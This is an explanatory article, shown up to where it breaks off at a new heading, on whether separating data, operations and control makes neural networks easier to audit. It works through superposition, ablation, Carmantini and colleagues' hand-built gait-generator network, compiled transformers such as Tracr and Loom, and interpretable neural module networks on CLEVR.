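# Modularity and Localised Operations as a Route to Transparent Neural Networks

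## What would it mean to separate data, operations and control in a neural network?

Modularity, in an artificial neural network, is the degree to which the network divides into parts that an investigator can describe, test or remove with little reference to the rest. Ordinary computer programs are highly modular. They keep data in one place and the instructions that change it in another, and a separate mechanism, called control (not to be confused with human oversight of AI), selects which instruction runs next. An inspector can examine each part on its own. A neural network that has learned from examples seldom divides this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Training produces a mass of numbers that jointly do everything. Researchers who study modular and localised networks ask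 whether a network can have separate data, operations and control, and whether that makes it easier to inspect.

### A network of two units

A unit in a neural network holds one number at a time. It computes that number by multiplying each input by a weight, adding the results and passing the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's values as its inputs. Training adjusts the weights so that the network produces the desired outputs.

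Consider a network that finds how far apart two numbers are. Its middle layer has two units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

The output is the sum of the two units' values. Inputs 5 and 2 give the units the values 3 and 0, and inputs 2 and 5 give them 0 and 3, so the output is 3 in both cases.

Each point in activation space is one possible set of values for the units of a network, or of a single layer. For this layer, the space is a plane, and every input maps to a point on one of the two axes. A layer of a large language model has thousands of units, so its activation space has thousands of dimensions.

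The toy network shows why control is hard to find in a neural network. One unit subtracts the second number from the first, and another subtracts the first from the second. Each subtraction takes effect only when its unit is above zero. No separate part selects between the two operations, because the unit that computes a subtraction also determines whether it takes effect.

### A machine that keeps the parts separate

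Compare a machine that runs from a look-up table. Carmantini, beim Graben and colleagues (2016), in *A modular architecture for transparent computation in Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a small Turing machine, a device that reads and writes one letter at a time on a tape. Its table has two rows:

| State | Letter read | Letter written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | o | a | right | q1 |
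| q1 | r | n | left | q1 |

The tape starts as "word", with the reading head on the "o" and the machine in state q0. The top row matches, so the machine writes "a", moves right and enters q1. The tape is now "ward" and the head is on the "r". The bottom row matches, so the machine replaces the "r" with "n", and the tape becomes "wand". No row covers state q1 with the letter "a", so the machine stops.

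The data are the tape, the position of the head and the current state. The operations are the right-hand part of each row (write, move, change state), and the control matches the state and letter against the left-hand part. Anyone can predict the effect of an edit from this table. If the top row writes "e" instead of "a", the tape will end as "wend". A table of a million rows is divided in the same way, but nobody could tell at a glance where a long run would end.

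### Why training mixes them

Part of the trouble is how networks store data. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Superposition* means representing more features than there are units, so that each unit helps represent several. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Let $f_1$ be 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, let $f_2$ be 1 if it mentions a dog and 0 otherwise, and let a single unit hold $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value then means French and a negative value means a dog. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because the unit then holds zero, as it does when neither is present.

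If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, that collision has probability $p^2$, and the expected squared error over the two features is $2p^2$. Reserving the unit for French and ignoring dogs gives an expected squared error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing makes the error fifty times smaller. Training that minimises error will therefore tend to favour sharing when features are rare, even though sharing makes the network harder to inspect. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small trained networks, including ones that had to fit five features into two dimensions.

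It is less certain whether large language models do the same. Their units are often *polysemantic*, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated features, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network with more features than units cannot give each feature its own unit. But Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for every feature. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) calls superposition an expected consequence of training densely connected networks and the central obstacle to localisation, which means assigning an operation to a definite set of units, weights or directions. The second claim is easier to accept, because polysemantic units make localisation harder whatever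 their cause. Overlap can also have benefits besides saving units. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that when features tend to occur together, as words do in real text, overlapping them can help a network recover them.

Shared weights mix the operations. A Turing machine uses only one row of its table at a time, but in an ordinary neural network layer every weight multiplies its input every time, whatever the task. Transformers, the design behind current language models, apply the same block of weights at each position in a text. Each block adds its result to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later blocks read. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that a fixed network can even be trained on several unrelated tasks. The same weights then serve all of them.

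Control is the hardest of the three to identify in a neural network. In a network with ReLU units, the pattern of units above and below zero determines which calculation the network performs on a given input. Two units allow at most four patterns, but a thousand allow up to $2^{1000}$, and there is no list of which ones matter. Many networks use smoother functions than ReLU, which have no sharp line between on and off.

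### Three meanings of "place"

Claims that an operation sits "in one place" can mean different things. The place may be a region of activation space, defined by the values the units hold. It may be a *subspace*, a set of directions in activation space that carry the information, possibly involving every unit. Or it may be a set of units or weights that one could point to in a diagram.

The French-and-dog unit separates its two features by region, with positive values for one and negative values for the other, which works as long as the two do not occur together. Both features still lie along the same line. Features can also be separated by direction. If two units hold $a - b$ and $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are unrelated quantities, both quantities can be recovered, because adding the units gives $2a$ and subtracting the first from the second gives $2b$. The quantities lie along perpendicular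 directions, so they do not overlap, and each unit responds to both only because those directions are turned 45 degrees from the axes. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to show that polysemantic units need not indicate superposition.

| Arrangement | By region | By subspace | By unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit holding $f_1 - f_2$ | separate | mixed | mixed |
| Two units holding $a - b$ and $a + b$ | mixed | separate | mixed |
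| The two subtracting units | separate | separate | separate |

The middle row would also describe an operation that uses only $a$ and another that uses only $b$. The two operations would look mixed together to an investigator who examined the network unit by unit, but separate to one who knew the right directions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that studying single units reveals little if a network keeps its information in subspaces that do not line up with them. Two operations can also have entirely separate weights and still write their results into the same units, as the blocks of a transformer do. Carmantini and colleagues claim more than one kind of separation for the three-layer network they construct. Its operations are distinguishable in activation space and also have definite locations in the network, while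 the data remain spread over several units.

### Structure, function and ablation

A wiring diagram with clear clusters does not settle what the clusters do. *Structural modularity* means dense connections within groups of units and few between them. *Functional specialisation* means that a part of the network does one job and that the job depends on that part. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, measure the structural kind with a score, $Q$, which is the share of connections that stay inside modules minus the share one would expect by chance. For two equal modules, each fully connected inside, with a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them present,

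$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

The score runs from 0, when the modules are as densely connected to each other as they are internally, to 0.5, when there are no connections between them. A score above 0.4 requires that fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between modules exist. Even above 0.4, Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation in their small trained networks, so having few connections between modules is poor evidence that the modules specialise.

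Evidence for specialisation usually comes from *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising a part of the network and seeing what changes. Researchers may set the part's values to zero, to their average, or to the values they take on some other input. If ablating part A harms job A and spares job B, both jobs may still rely on the same machinery, with job A being more fragile. A *double dissociation* adds the reverse result, in which ablating part B harms job B and spares job A. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare methods from neuroscience with those used on artificial networks, and they rate a double dissociation as the stronger evidence.

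The two subtracting units pass this test. Setting $h_1$ to zero makes the network fail only when the first number is larger, and ablating $h_2$ has the opposite effect. The units holding $a - b$ and $a + b$ fail the test. If either is set to zero, the network can recover neither $a$ nor $b$ properly, although removing the right direction would delete $a$ and leave $b$ untouched. A failed dissociation may therefore mean only that the experimenter removed the wrong direction. A successful dissociation is not proof either. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience work showing that studies that damage one site at a time can mislead, even when they find double dissociations.

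### Eliminative and transparent connectionism

The idea of building the separation into a network, instead of looking for it afterwards, comes from an old dispute in cognitive science. Connectionism is the attempt to explain thought with networks of simple units. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) briefly traces how Steven Pinker and Alan Prince divided it into two kinds in 1988. In *implementational* connectionism, the network carries out a symbolic system, and its groups of units correspond to that system's symbols and steps. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) reports their definition of *eliminative* connectionism, in which no such principled correspondence exists and a symbolic description is at best a convenient approximation.

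Carmantini and colleagues use "eliminative" with a slightly different stress, on opacity. They argue that researchers can compare and cluster the representations that emerge in training, but cannot tell from the clusters how the underlying symbols fit together. They contrast this with *transparent* connectionism, which starts from the symbolic structure and derives the network's values from it. A typical method pairs each element with a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" is paired with subject, "chase" with verb and "dogs" with object. Each pair gets its own pattern of values, and the patterns are added together to represent the sentence. Without the roles, "dogs chase cats" would produce the same total. Because the designer chose the encoding, they can decode it at every step.

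Ten years later, the contrast looks weaker. McCoy and colleagues took networks that nobody had designed this way, including seven large language models, and approximated their internal representations with explicit pairs of elements and roles. When they replaced the original representations with these approximations, the networks behaved much as before. They could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model acted as if the lawyer were the clever one. In one model, such edits worked about 90 per cent of the time. They conclude that trained networks are close to symbolic systems but not quite the same. They call this view *limitivism* and place it between the eliminative and implementational positions.

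That result undercuts the view that learned representations must be opaque, but it concerns only the data. McCoy and colleagues leave to future work how a network produces these structures and how its later parts process them, which are the questions about operations and control.

### What "easier to audit" means

To audit a network, in the sense that matters for modularity, is to answer five questions about it:

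1. Which operations exist?
2. When does each one run?
3. What does each one read and write?
4. Does anything else affect the output?
5. Does a stated change have the predicted effect?

For the two-row Turing machine, we can answer all five questions from the table. For a trained network, each answer needs evidence, and evidence for one answer rarely supports another. For example, an investigator may show that a layer contains some information without showing that any operation reads it. Shi and colleagues similarly grade claims about features, from the claim that a feature is present to an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

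The fourth question is the easiest to neglect. Barez and colleagues describe two relevant tests. The first ablates the supposed mechanism and measures how much of the behaviour is lost, and the second neutralises everything else and measures how much of the behaviour survives. An explanation can do well on the first test and badly on the second if the part it names matters but does not act alone. The first test can also make a component look less important than it is, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for its loss.

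Answering the fifth question takes more than the ability to influence the network. Seet and colleagues distinguish interpretability from controllability, since adding well-chosen values to a model's activations can reliably shift its behaviour even when the mechanism is unknown. A change counts towards an audit only if the auditor predicts its effect from the account of the operations before the test. Such predictions make an account *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the network computes as well as what it outputs.

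A separated network is easier to audit if an inspector can answer more of these questions about it than about an ordinary network, or can answer them with less work or more certainty. For a fair comparison, the two networks have to do the same job about equally well, because a smaller or weaker network is usually easier to read whether or not it is divided into parts.

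## How does a network built with these parts separated work?

Carmantini and colleagues start with a machine that follows a look-up table, and they calculate every weight of a neural network from that table, without training. They write the machine's configuration as a string of symbols and represent the string as a point in a square. The network then moves the point to the exact position that represents the next string the table would produce. They published the final version in *Neural Networks* in 2017.

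### From a table to a string

A machine's *configuration* is all of its data at one moment. The configuration of the machine that turned "word" into "wand" fits into one string if the state sits in the tape just to the left of the head, with a dot between them:

$$w\,q_0\,.\,o\,r\,d \;\to\; w\,a\,q_1\,.\,r\,d \;\to\; w\,q_1\,.\,a\,n\,d$$

Only the symbols next to the dot change, and they alone determine the change. Carmantini and colleagues generalise this into the *versatile shift*, which replaces whatever stands in a fixed window around the dot and then moves the dot. One step on a sequence $s$ is

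$$\Omega(s) = \sigma^{F(s)}\big(s \oplus G(s)\big)$$

where $G$ gives the replacement, $\oplus$ puts it in place, $\sigma$ moves the dot one place to the left, and $F$ gives the number of places to move it. Their example has a window of one letter on each side and two rules. The first replaces "o.r" with "a.n" and leaves the dot alone. The second replaces "a.n" with "on.dere" and moves the dot one place left. Starting from "wo.rd", the first step gives "wa.nd". The second gives "won.dered" and, once the dot has moved, "wo.ndered".

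The second rule makes the string longer, which Cristopher Moore's earlier generalized shift could not do because it only swapped symbols one for one. A generalized shift can still simulate any Turing machine, but other kinds of machine would first have to run on a simulated Turing machine, which may take several steps for each of theirs. A versatile shift can simulate a range of machines with one step for each of theirs, so someone inspecting the network can match each of its steps to a step of the original program.

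### From a string to a point

A *Gödel encoding* turns a string into a number by treating its symbols as digits. If the alphabet has $g$ symbols and $\gamma$ numbers them from 0 to $g-1$, the string $d_1 d_2 d_3 \ldots$ becomes

$$\psi(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma(d_k)\, g^{-k}$$

In a two-letter alphabet with a = 0 and b = 1, the string "bab" followed only by a's becomes the binary fraction 0.101, which is 0.625 in decimal. Doubling this number and subtracting 1 removes the leading b and leaves 0.25, the code for "ab". Halving 0.25 and adding 0.5 puts the b back. Adding and removing symbols are therefore both affine maps, which have the form $\lambda x + a$ (here $a$ is a constant, not the letter).

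A dotted sequence has two halves, so it gives two numbers. The left half, read outwards from the dot, gives $x$, and the right half gives $y$. Every configuration becomes a point in a square with sides of length 1. The symbols nearest the dot are the leading digits, so all configurations that share those symbols lie in the same rectangle, or *cell*. They also need the same replacement, because the rule depends on nothing else. Each cell therefore has a single map:

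$$x' = \lambda_x x + a_x, \qquad y' = \lambda_y y + a_y$$

The table is now a grid. The data are the point's position, the operations are the maps, and control means finding the cell that contains the point.

### The three layers

The network has a layer for each of these. The *configuration layer* holds the data in two units, $c_x$ and $c_y$, whose values are the coordinates of the point.

The *branch selection layer* does the controlling. It has one unit for each column of the grid and one for each row:

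$$b_x^i = H(c_x - \xi_i), \qquad b_y^j = H(c_y - \eta_j)$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the left edge of column $i$, $\eta_j$ is the lower edge of row $j$, and $H$ is a step function, equal to 1 when its input is zero or more and to 0 otherwise. A point in the third column switches on the first three column units, so the network still has to single out the third. Each column unit does this by exciting the operations in its own column and inhibiting those in the column before, both with strength $h/2$. The rows work the same way. The signals that reach the cell in column $i$ and row $j$ are

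$$B_x^i = \tfrac{h}{2}\,(b_x^i - b_x^{i+1}), \qquad B_y^j = \tfrac{h}{2}\,(b_y^j - b_y^{j+1})$$

with the second term missing for the last column and the last row. The two signals add up to $h$ in the cell that contains the point, to $h/2$ in the other cells of its row and column, and to 0 everywhere else.

The *linear transformation layer* holds the operations, as one pair of units per cell:

$$t_k^{i,j} = R\big((B_x^i + B_y^j - h) + a_k^{i,j} + \lambda_k^{i,j} c_k\big), \qquad k = x \text{ or } y$$

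$R$ is the ReLU function. The constant $-h$ suppresses every pair unless the control layer cancels it in full. For this to work, $h/2$ must be at least as large as the largest value of $\lambda + a$ in the network. The selected pair then outputs the new coordinates, and the others output zero. The configuration layer adds these outputs, $c_x = R(\sum t_x)$ and $c_y = R(\sum t_y)$, and the next step begins.

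In the two-unit network that subtracted numbers, each unit's own subtraction determined whether it was active. In the network with separated parts, an operation unit is also a ReLU unit, but another layer pushes it above or below zero.

### A gait generator worked by hand

Carmantini and colleagues' first example comes from a 1966 experiment in which Shik and colleagues stimulated a cat's midbrain. As the current rose, the cat changed from a walk to a trot and then to a gallop. The network models only the walk and the gallop. Each of its four states represents the leg that touches the ground: left hind (1), right hind (2), left fore (3) or right fore (4).

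| State | Code ($x$) | Next state, low input | Next state, high input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Low input produces the walk (1, 3, 2, 4), and high input produces the gallop (1, 2, 3, 4). The code is $y = 0$ for low input and $y = 0.5$ for high input, so the grid has four columns and two rows.

The table determines the maps. Changing the state adds the difference between two codes to $x$, so $\lambda_x$ is always 1 and $a_x$ is that difference. Using up an input symbol doubles $y$ and then subtracts 1 if the symbol was "high". The largest $\lambda + a$ is therefore 2, and $h = 4$ is just enough.

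Put the network in the first state with high input, so that $c_x = 0$ and $c_y = 0.5$. Only the first column unit is on, since the others have thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Both row units are on, since 0.5 reaches the second threshold exactly. The signal is 2 for the first column and 0 for the other columns, and it is 0 for the low row and 2 for the high row. The eight $x$-units then compute the following:

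| Cell | $a_x$ | Control signal | Sum before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, low | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| State 2, low | 0.5 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| State 3, low | −0.25 | 0 | −4.25 | 0 |
| State 4, low | −0.75 | 0 | −4.75 | 0 |
| **State 1, high** | **0.25** | **4** | **0.25** | **0.25** |
| State 2, high | 0.25 | 2 | −1.75 | 0 |
| State 3, high | 0.25 | 2 | −1.75 | 0 |
| State 4, high | −0.75 | 2 | −2.75 | 0 |

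Only one cell receives the full 4. The outputs add up to 0.25, the code for the second state, as the table specifies. If the input stays high, the next steps give 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, and the gallop starts again.

The $y$-unit of the same cell outputs 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, which would make the next input low. This does not affect the simulation, because Carmantini and colleagues set $c_y$ from outside as the level of stimulation. When they raised it gradually, the network switched abruptly from walking to galloping, as the cat did. This is weak evidence about cats, because the switch is abrupt only due to a threshold the designers set at 0.5. But it shows that someone who knows the layout can vary a symbolic input continuously and know in advance where the behaviour will change.

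### What happens when units are cut

The results of the following ablations are derived here from the equations. They are not experiments from the paper.

Cutting the pair of units for the first state with high input stops the gallop. When the network is in state 1 and the input is high, no operation unit is active, so $c_x$ becomes 0. Because 0 is the code for state 1, the network stays there and the left hind leg comes down repeatedly. The walk never uses this pair, so it is unaffected, and the stuck network will start to walk if the stimulation falls. Cutting the pair for the first state with low input stops the walk but not the gallop, so the two gaits show a double dissociation. Even so, each pair holds only one of a gait's four steps, not the whole gait.

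Cutting the pair for the fourth state with high input does not change the sequence of states. The pair normally sends the network from state 4 to state 1 by outputting 0, and a cut pair also outputs 0. An investigator who relied on this test would conclude that the pair did nothing, although it carries out a quarter of the gallop.

These two results differ because of the codes assigned to the states, which are arbitrary. Suppose the designer had given states 2, 3 and 4 the codes 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and state 1 the code 0.75. The intact network would walk and gallop as before. Cutting the pair for state 1 with high input would now be harmless, because its correct output, state 2, has the code 0. Cutting the pair for state 4 would send the network to state 2 instead of state 1, and the gallop would no longer include the left hind leg. Setting a unit to zero removes its contribution only if zero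 represents no signal, but in this network zero is the code for a state.

Changing the weight $a_x$ for state 4 with high input from −0.75 to −0.5 in the original numbering avoids the problem. The output becomes 0.25, and the gallop runs 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4. We can predict this from the table without running the network.

Damage to the control layer has a different effect again. Removing the row unit with the threshold of 0.5 fixes the signal for the low row at 2 and the signal for the high row at 0, whatever the input. The network then walks at every level of stimulation, because nothing selects the four galloping operations, which are all still intact.

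### Machines inside machines

The same method can join several machines. Carmantini and colleagues' second example parses German sentences whose pronoun could be the subject or the object. After "sah sie" ("saw she" or "saw her"), readers expect "sie" to be the subject, and must revise this reading if the next words are "der Schmuggler" ("the smuggler", in the form used for subjects). The network contains one recogniser for each word order and a repair rule that converts one analysis into the other. A diagnosis machine compares the parse with the one from the previous step and signals an error if nothing has changed. A strategy machine with three states then switches to the repair rule and afterwards to the second recogniser.

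The whole network has 266 units. An additional selection layer turns the recognisers and the repair rule on and off, as the ordinary selection layer does with pairs of units, so an entire subnetwork acts as an operation. The theory does not yet fully cover this, because versatile shifts have no way of calling one another, so the designers added the calling mechanism directly to the network.

They also averaged the activity of all the units over 100 runs and found that it stayed high for longer when a sentence needed repair. They compare this with the P600, an electrical brain response about 600 milliseconds after a word that forces a reader to reanalyse the sentence. Three of the same researchers later undermined the comparison in *Invariants for neural automata* (Uria-Albizuri, Carmantini and colleagues, 2023), which proved that average activity depends on how the designer numbers the symbols.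 Two networks can therefore run the same program step for step and still differ in average activity. The measurements that do not change when the symbols are renumbered are step functions, which are constant on each of certain groups of configurations. These groups depend on which symbols in a string are equal to each other. Anyone who inspects activations without knowing the numbering could therefore mistake an effect of the numbering for a property of the program.

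### Size, noise and learning

If $n_\alpha$ strings can appear in the window to the left of the dot and $n_\beta$ to the right, the network needs

$$n_{\text{units}} = 2 + n_\alpha + n_\beta + 2 n_\alpha n_\beta + 1$$

These are the two configuration units, the control units, two operation units per cell, and one always-on unit that supplies the constants. The gait generator has four states and two inputs, so the total is 2 + 4 + 2 + 16 + 1 = 25 units. The paper's text gives 22 in one place and 24 in another. Leaving out the constant unit would explain 24, and leaving out the configuration units as well would explain 22.

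A *universal* Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that a network of about 1,000 units can be universal, and their 1995 version needed 886. Carmantini and colleagues use 259 units to simulate the same machine, which Marvin Minsky designed with seven states and four symbols, and 223 to simulate a smaller machine with six states. Producing such networks is now routine. The software in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) generates Siegelmann and Sontag's network, or an equivalent transformer, from a description of the Turing machine.

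The formula gives unusually low unit counts for small universal machines because they have tiny alphabets. For a Turing machine, the number of cells is the number of states times the square of the number of symbols. The machine that writes "wand" has two states and seven symbols, counting the blank, so the full grid would take 220 units for a table of two rows, and most of its cells would never be used.

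Noise is a more serious weakness. Neighbouring cells touch, and in the gait generator the code for each state lies exactly on a boundary. If $c_x$ comes out as 0.2499 instead of 0.25, the network treats the second state as the first and applies the wrong operation, so the gallop falls one beat behind. This failure is mild because $x$ encodes only the state. In a Turing machine the two numbers hold the whole tape, and every map that removes a leading symbol multiplies both the number and any error in it by $g$. Precision also limits the length of the tape. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits, enough for 26 letters from a four-letter alphabet.

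Siegelmann and Sontag's remedy, a *Cantor encoding*, would work here too. It leaves gaps between the codes. For two symbols, one can write numbers in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3. Strings that begin with the first symbol then lie below 0.5, and those that begin with the second lie at 0.75 or above. A threshold at 0.625 tolerates any error smaller than 0.125. The gaps make the leading symbol easier to read reliably, but errors further along the string still grow as symbols are removed, and each symbol takes up more digits.

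The network also cannot learn. Training usually works by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that reduces the error. This requires the error to vary smoothly with the weights throughout the network. Carmantini and colleagues say that the Gödel encoding prevents this, and the step functions in the control layer are a further obstacle, since a small change in their input usually leaves their output unchanged. They point out that only the weights from the configuration layer to the operations vary with the program, so one might in principle read a *learned* program from those weights. They had no trained network to test this on.

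### Later networks written instead of trained

More recent designs keep the principle and change what each part looks like.

| Network | Data | Operations | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait generator | two units | one pair of units per cell | threshold units |
| Tracr | one subspace per variable | attention heads and other blocks | a fixed order of layers |
| Modular Neural Computer | external memory | one small network per step of the algorithm | gates, one open at a time |
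| Loom | a grid of numbers | shared subtraction, with separate preparation for each instruction | the program and a counter |

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, giving each variable its own subspace of the residual stream. One example, which computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", needs 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of two variables. First a block marks every position that holds an "x", and then an attention head, which moves information between positions, averages these marks. Every operation runs on every input in a fixed order, so there is no selection of operations to inspect.

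Tracr was meant for testing interpretability methods on networks whose workings are already known. Lindner and colleagues also tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by using gradient descent to train a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs changed. Their average cosine similarity to the original outputs was about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The compiled network had used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a number, while the compressed one represented the position on a single scale. The compiler's labels were no longer exact, even though only one matrix was trained and the training objective explicitly rewarded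 staying close to the original layers' outputs.

Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, puts the data in an external memory with one number per slot, which makes them much easier to read than a tape packed into the digits of a fraction. A controller opens one gate at a time and chooses the memory addresses. To find the smallest number in a list, the network has three modules: one copies the first number into a slot for the minimum, one compares that slot with the next number, and one stops. With the list 7, 3, 5, the minimum slot holds 7, then 3, then 3 again. The comparison is exact, because

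$$\min(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2 - |x_1 - x_2|}{2}$$

and two ReLU units are enough to compute $|x_1 - x_2|$. As in the gait generator, all modules receive the data at every step, and a closed gate forces a module's output to zero.

Leon's most ambitious example runs A*, a standard method for finding the path through a graph with the lowest total edge weight. It has six modules with names such as ExpandAction, and on a seven-node graph it finds the best path, which has a total weight of 8. But Leon compiled the controller and modules from a list of the situations that can arise on that one graph, so the network is exact there but is not a general A* solver. A reader who trusted the module names would expect it to work on other graphs. Even in a network built for inspection, an auditor therefore has to check which inputs a module's name is accurate for.

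Loom (Turkcan, 2026), an eight-layer transformer, comes closer to an ordinary computer. It executes one instruction per pass and feeds its output back in as the next input. It has 22 instructions and runs programs compiled from a subset of the programming language C, including a playable game of Snake and a Sudoku solver. The weights are the same for every program. The program is stored in the grid of numbers that the network processes, along with the memory and a counter that points to the current instruction. Someone who understood every weight would therefore know what each instruction does, but not which program the network will run.

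All 22 of Loom's instructions share one layer that subtracts. To copy a value, the network subtracts zero from it; to add $c$ to $b$, it computes $b - (-c)$; and to increase a number by one, it subtracts −1. An earlier layer prepares the inputs, using units that each respond to only one instruction. Removing the subtraction layer would disable every instruction, while removing the single unit that prepares "increase by one" should affect only that instruction. This design is efficient, and it makes Loom no less transparent to a reader who has the documentation. Separate operations can therefore be well defined even in a network where they share most of their machinery.

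Loom also handles noise better than the gait generator. It stores every binary digit as −1 or +1, and its last layer resets any value within 0.1 of either to that exact number. Loom passed all 111 tests that Turkcan ran. It can still fail because it uses attention. One instruction searches memory for a value and returns its address. If the value occurs twice, attention averages the two addresses, and the result is not a valid address. The compiler relies on the value occurring only once but does not check that it does.

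### What the transparency owes to the builder

In each of these networks, someone knew the program before there were any weights. The equations for the gait generator are readable because its designers chose and published the codes, thresholds and order of the cells. Without that information, a reader could not tell what a value such as 0.25 means. One might suspect that these networks are understandable mostly because they are documented, and that separating their parts adds little.

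Recent evidence partly contradicts this. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) studies networks that language models write directly, weight by weight, without running any code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The network has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and asked each to translate them into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both models, two units track the direction of the ball, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, so the network plays without using information about them.

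The translation succeeded even when the models had no information about the game. A reader therefore does not need the builder's notes, at least for a small and sparse network, but the network must contain a program to find. The same two models also recovered the programs, including their mistakes, from weaker written networks, one of which scored a single point. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own, Astra could identify where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action does what.

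Exact construction is not enough to explain a network either. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes a compiler that builds a trained network's calculations into the weights of a larger language model, which reproduces them exactly. The builder knows precisely where the embedded network is and how the host runs it, but not what the embedded network learned, because its calculations came from training and were not written by a person.

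The need for a known program also limits what people or models can build this way. Trained networks recognise handwritten digits easily, but there is no short list of rules for doing so. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier without access to any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and its networks were right about 50 per cent of the time. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit is right 82 per cent of the time, and a trained network of the same size and shape is right 97 per cent of the time.

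## Do modules given separate jobs by design learn those jobs?

Where nobody can write the rules, a designer can still choose a network's modules, name them and connect them, then let gradient descent find the weights. The names describe only what the designer intends each module to do. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups tested whether trained modules do the jobs they were named for.

### Answering a question with small networks

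Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced *neural module networks* in 2015 to answer questions about pictures. A program generator translates the question into a short program. Each instruction in the program calls a module, a small trained network with one job, such as finding the metal objects. The system joins the modules in the order the program gives, so each question gets its own network built from the same set of modules. The program is the control, the modules are the operations, and the data are the values that one module passes to the next. These values form the *interface* between modules.

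Early versions did not combine high accuracy with data that people could read. The modules in the 2015 network passed each other images that marked the relevant regions, but the network correctly answered only 72.1 per cent of the questions in CLEVR, a test built on computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In 2017 Justin Johnson and colleagues reached 96.9 per cent with modules that exchanged large blocks of numbers, which nobody could easily interpret.

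Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, kept Johnson's program generator and narrowed the interface. In their network, a module that locates things can pass on only a *mask*, a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each region of the picture. Suppose someone asks, "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" Six modules run in turn:

| Module | What its output should mark |
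|---|---|
| Attention[large] | all large objects |
| Attention[metal] | the large metal objects |
| Attention[sphere] | the large metal sphere |
| Relate[right] | everything to the right of that sphere |
| Attention[cube] | the cube in that region |
| Query[color] | no mask: a block of numbers that encodes the colour |

Each Attention module multiplies the picture's features by the mask it receives, applies learned filters and produces a new mask. The multiplication removes features wherever the old mask is zero, so a module cannot bypass the step before it. The And and Or modules need no training because they take the smaller and larger, respectively, of two mask values at each position. A final classifier turns the last module's output into a word, such as "blue".

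This network answered 99.1 per cent of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6 per cent for people. The masks also helped its designers improve it. When an early version mistook a cylinder for a sphere, the mask showed that a 14 by 14 grid was too coarse to separate objects that were close together. Switching to a 28 by 28 grid fixed the error.

Mascharka and colleagues then measured how often the centre of a highlighted area fell on the right object. At first the masks had a recall of 0.86, so they marked most of the right objects, but a precision of only 0.41, mainly because they also lit up empty background. Because the later modules ignored the background, these stray highlights did not reduce accuracy, so training did not remove them. A small penalty on brightness raised precision to 0.90. This made the network much easier to read, but its accuracy did not reflect the improvement,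 slipping from 98.7 to 98.5 per cent. The finer grid then brought precision to 0.98 and recall to 0.99.

The Query modules, which also do the counting, produce no mask, so an inspector can see which object the network used but not how it recognised the colour or arrived at a number. The modules' names also describe what they do only on familiar inputs. In one experiment, the training scenes had cubes only in grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders only in red, green, purple or cyan. When the researchers swapped the two sets of colours, overall accuracy fell from 98.8 to 75.4 per cent, and the share of shapes identified correctly fell from 90 to 22 per cent. The cube module missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder, so it had learned something closer to "cube in a colour that cubes usually have". The masks made this fault easy to diagnose, but someone first had to think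 of testing the swapped colours.

### Modules that take over each other's work

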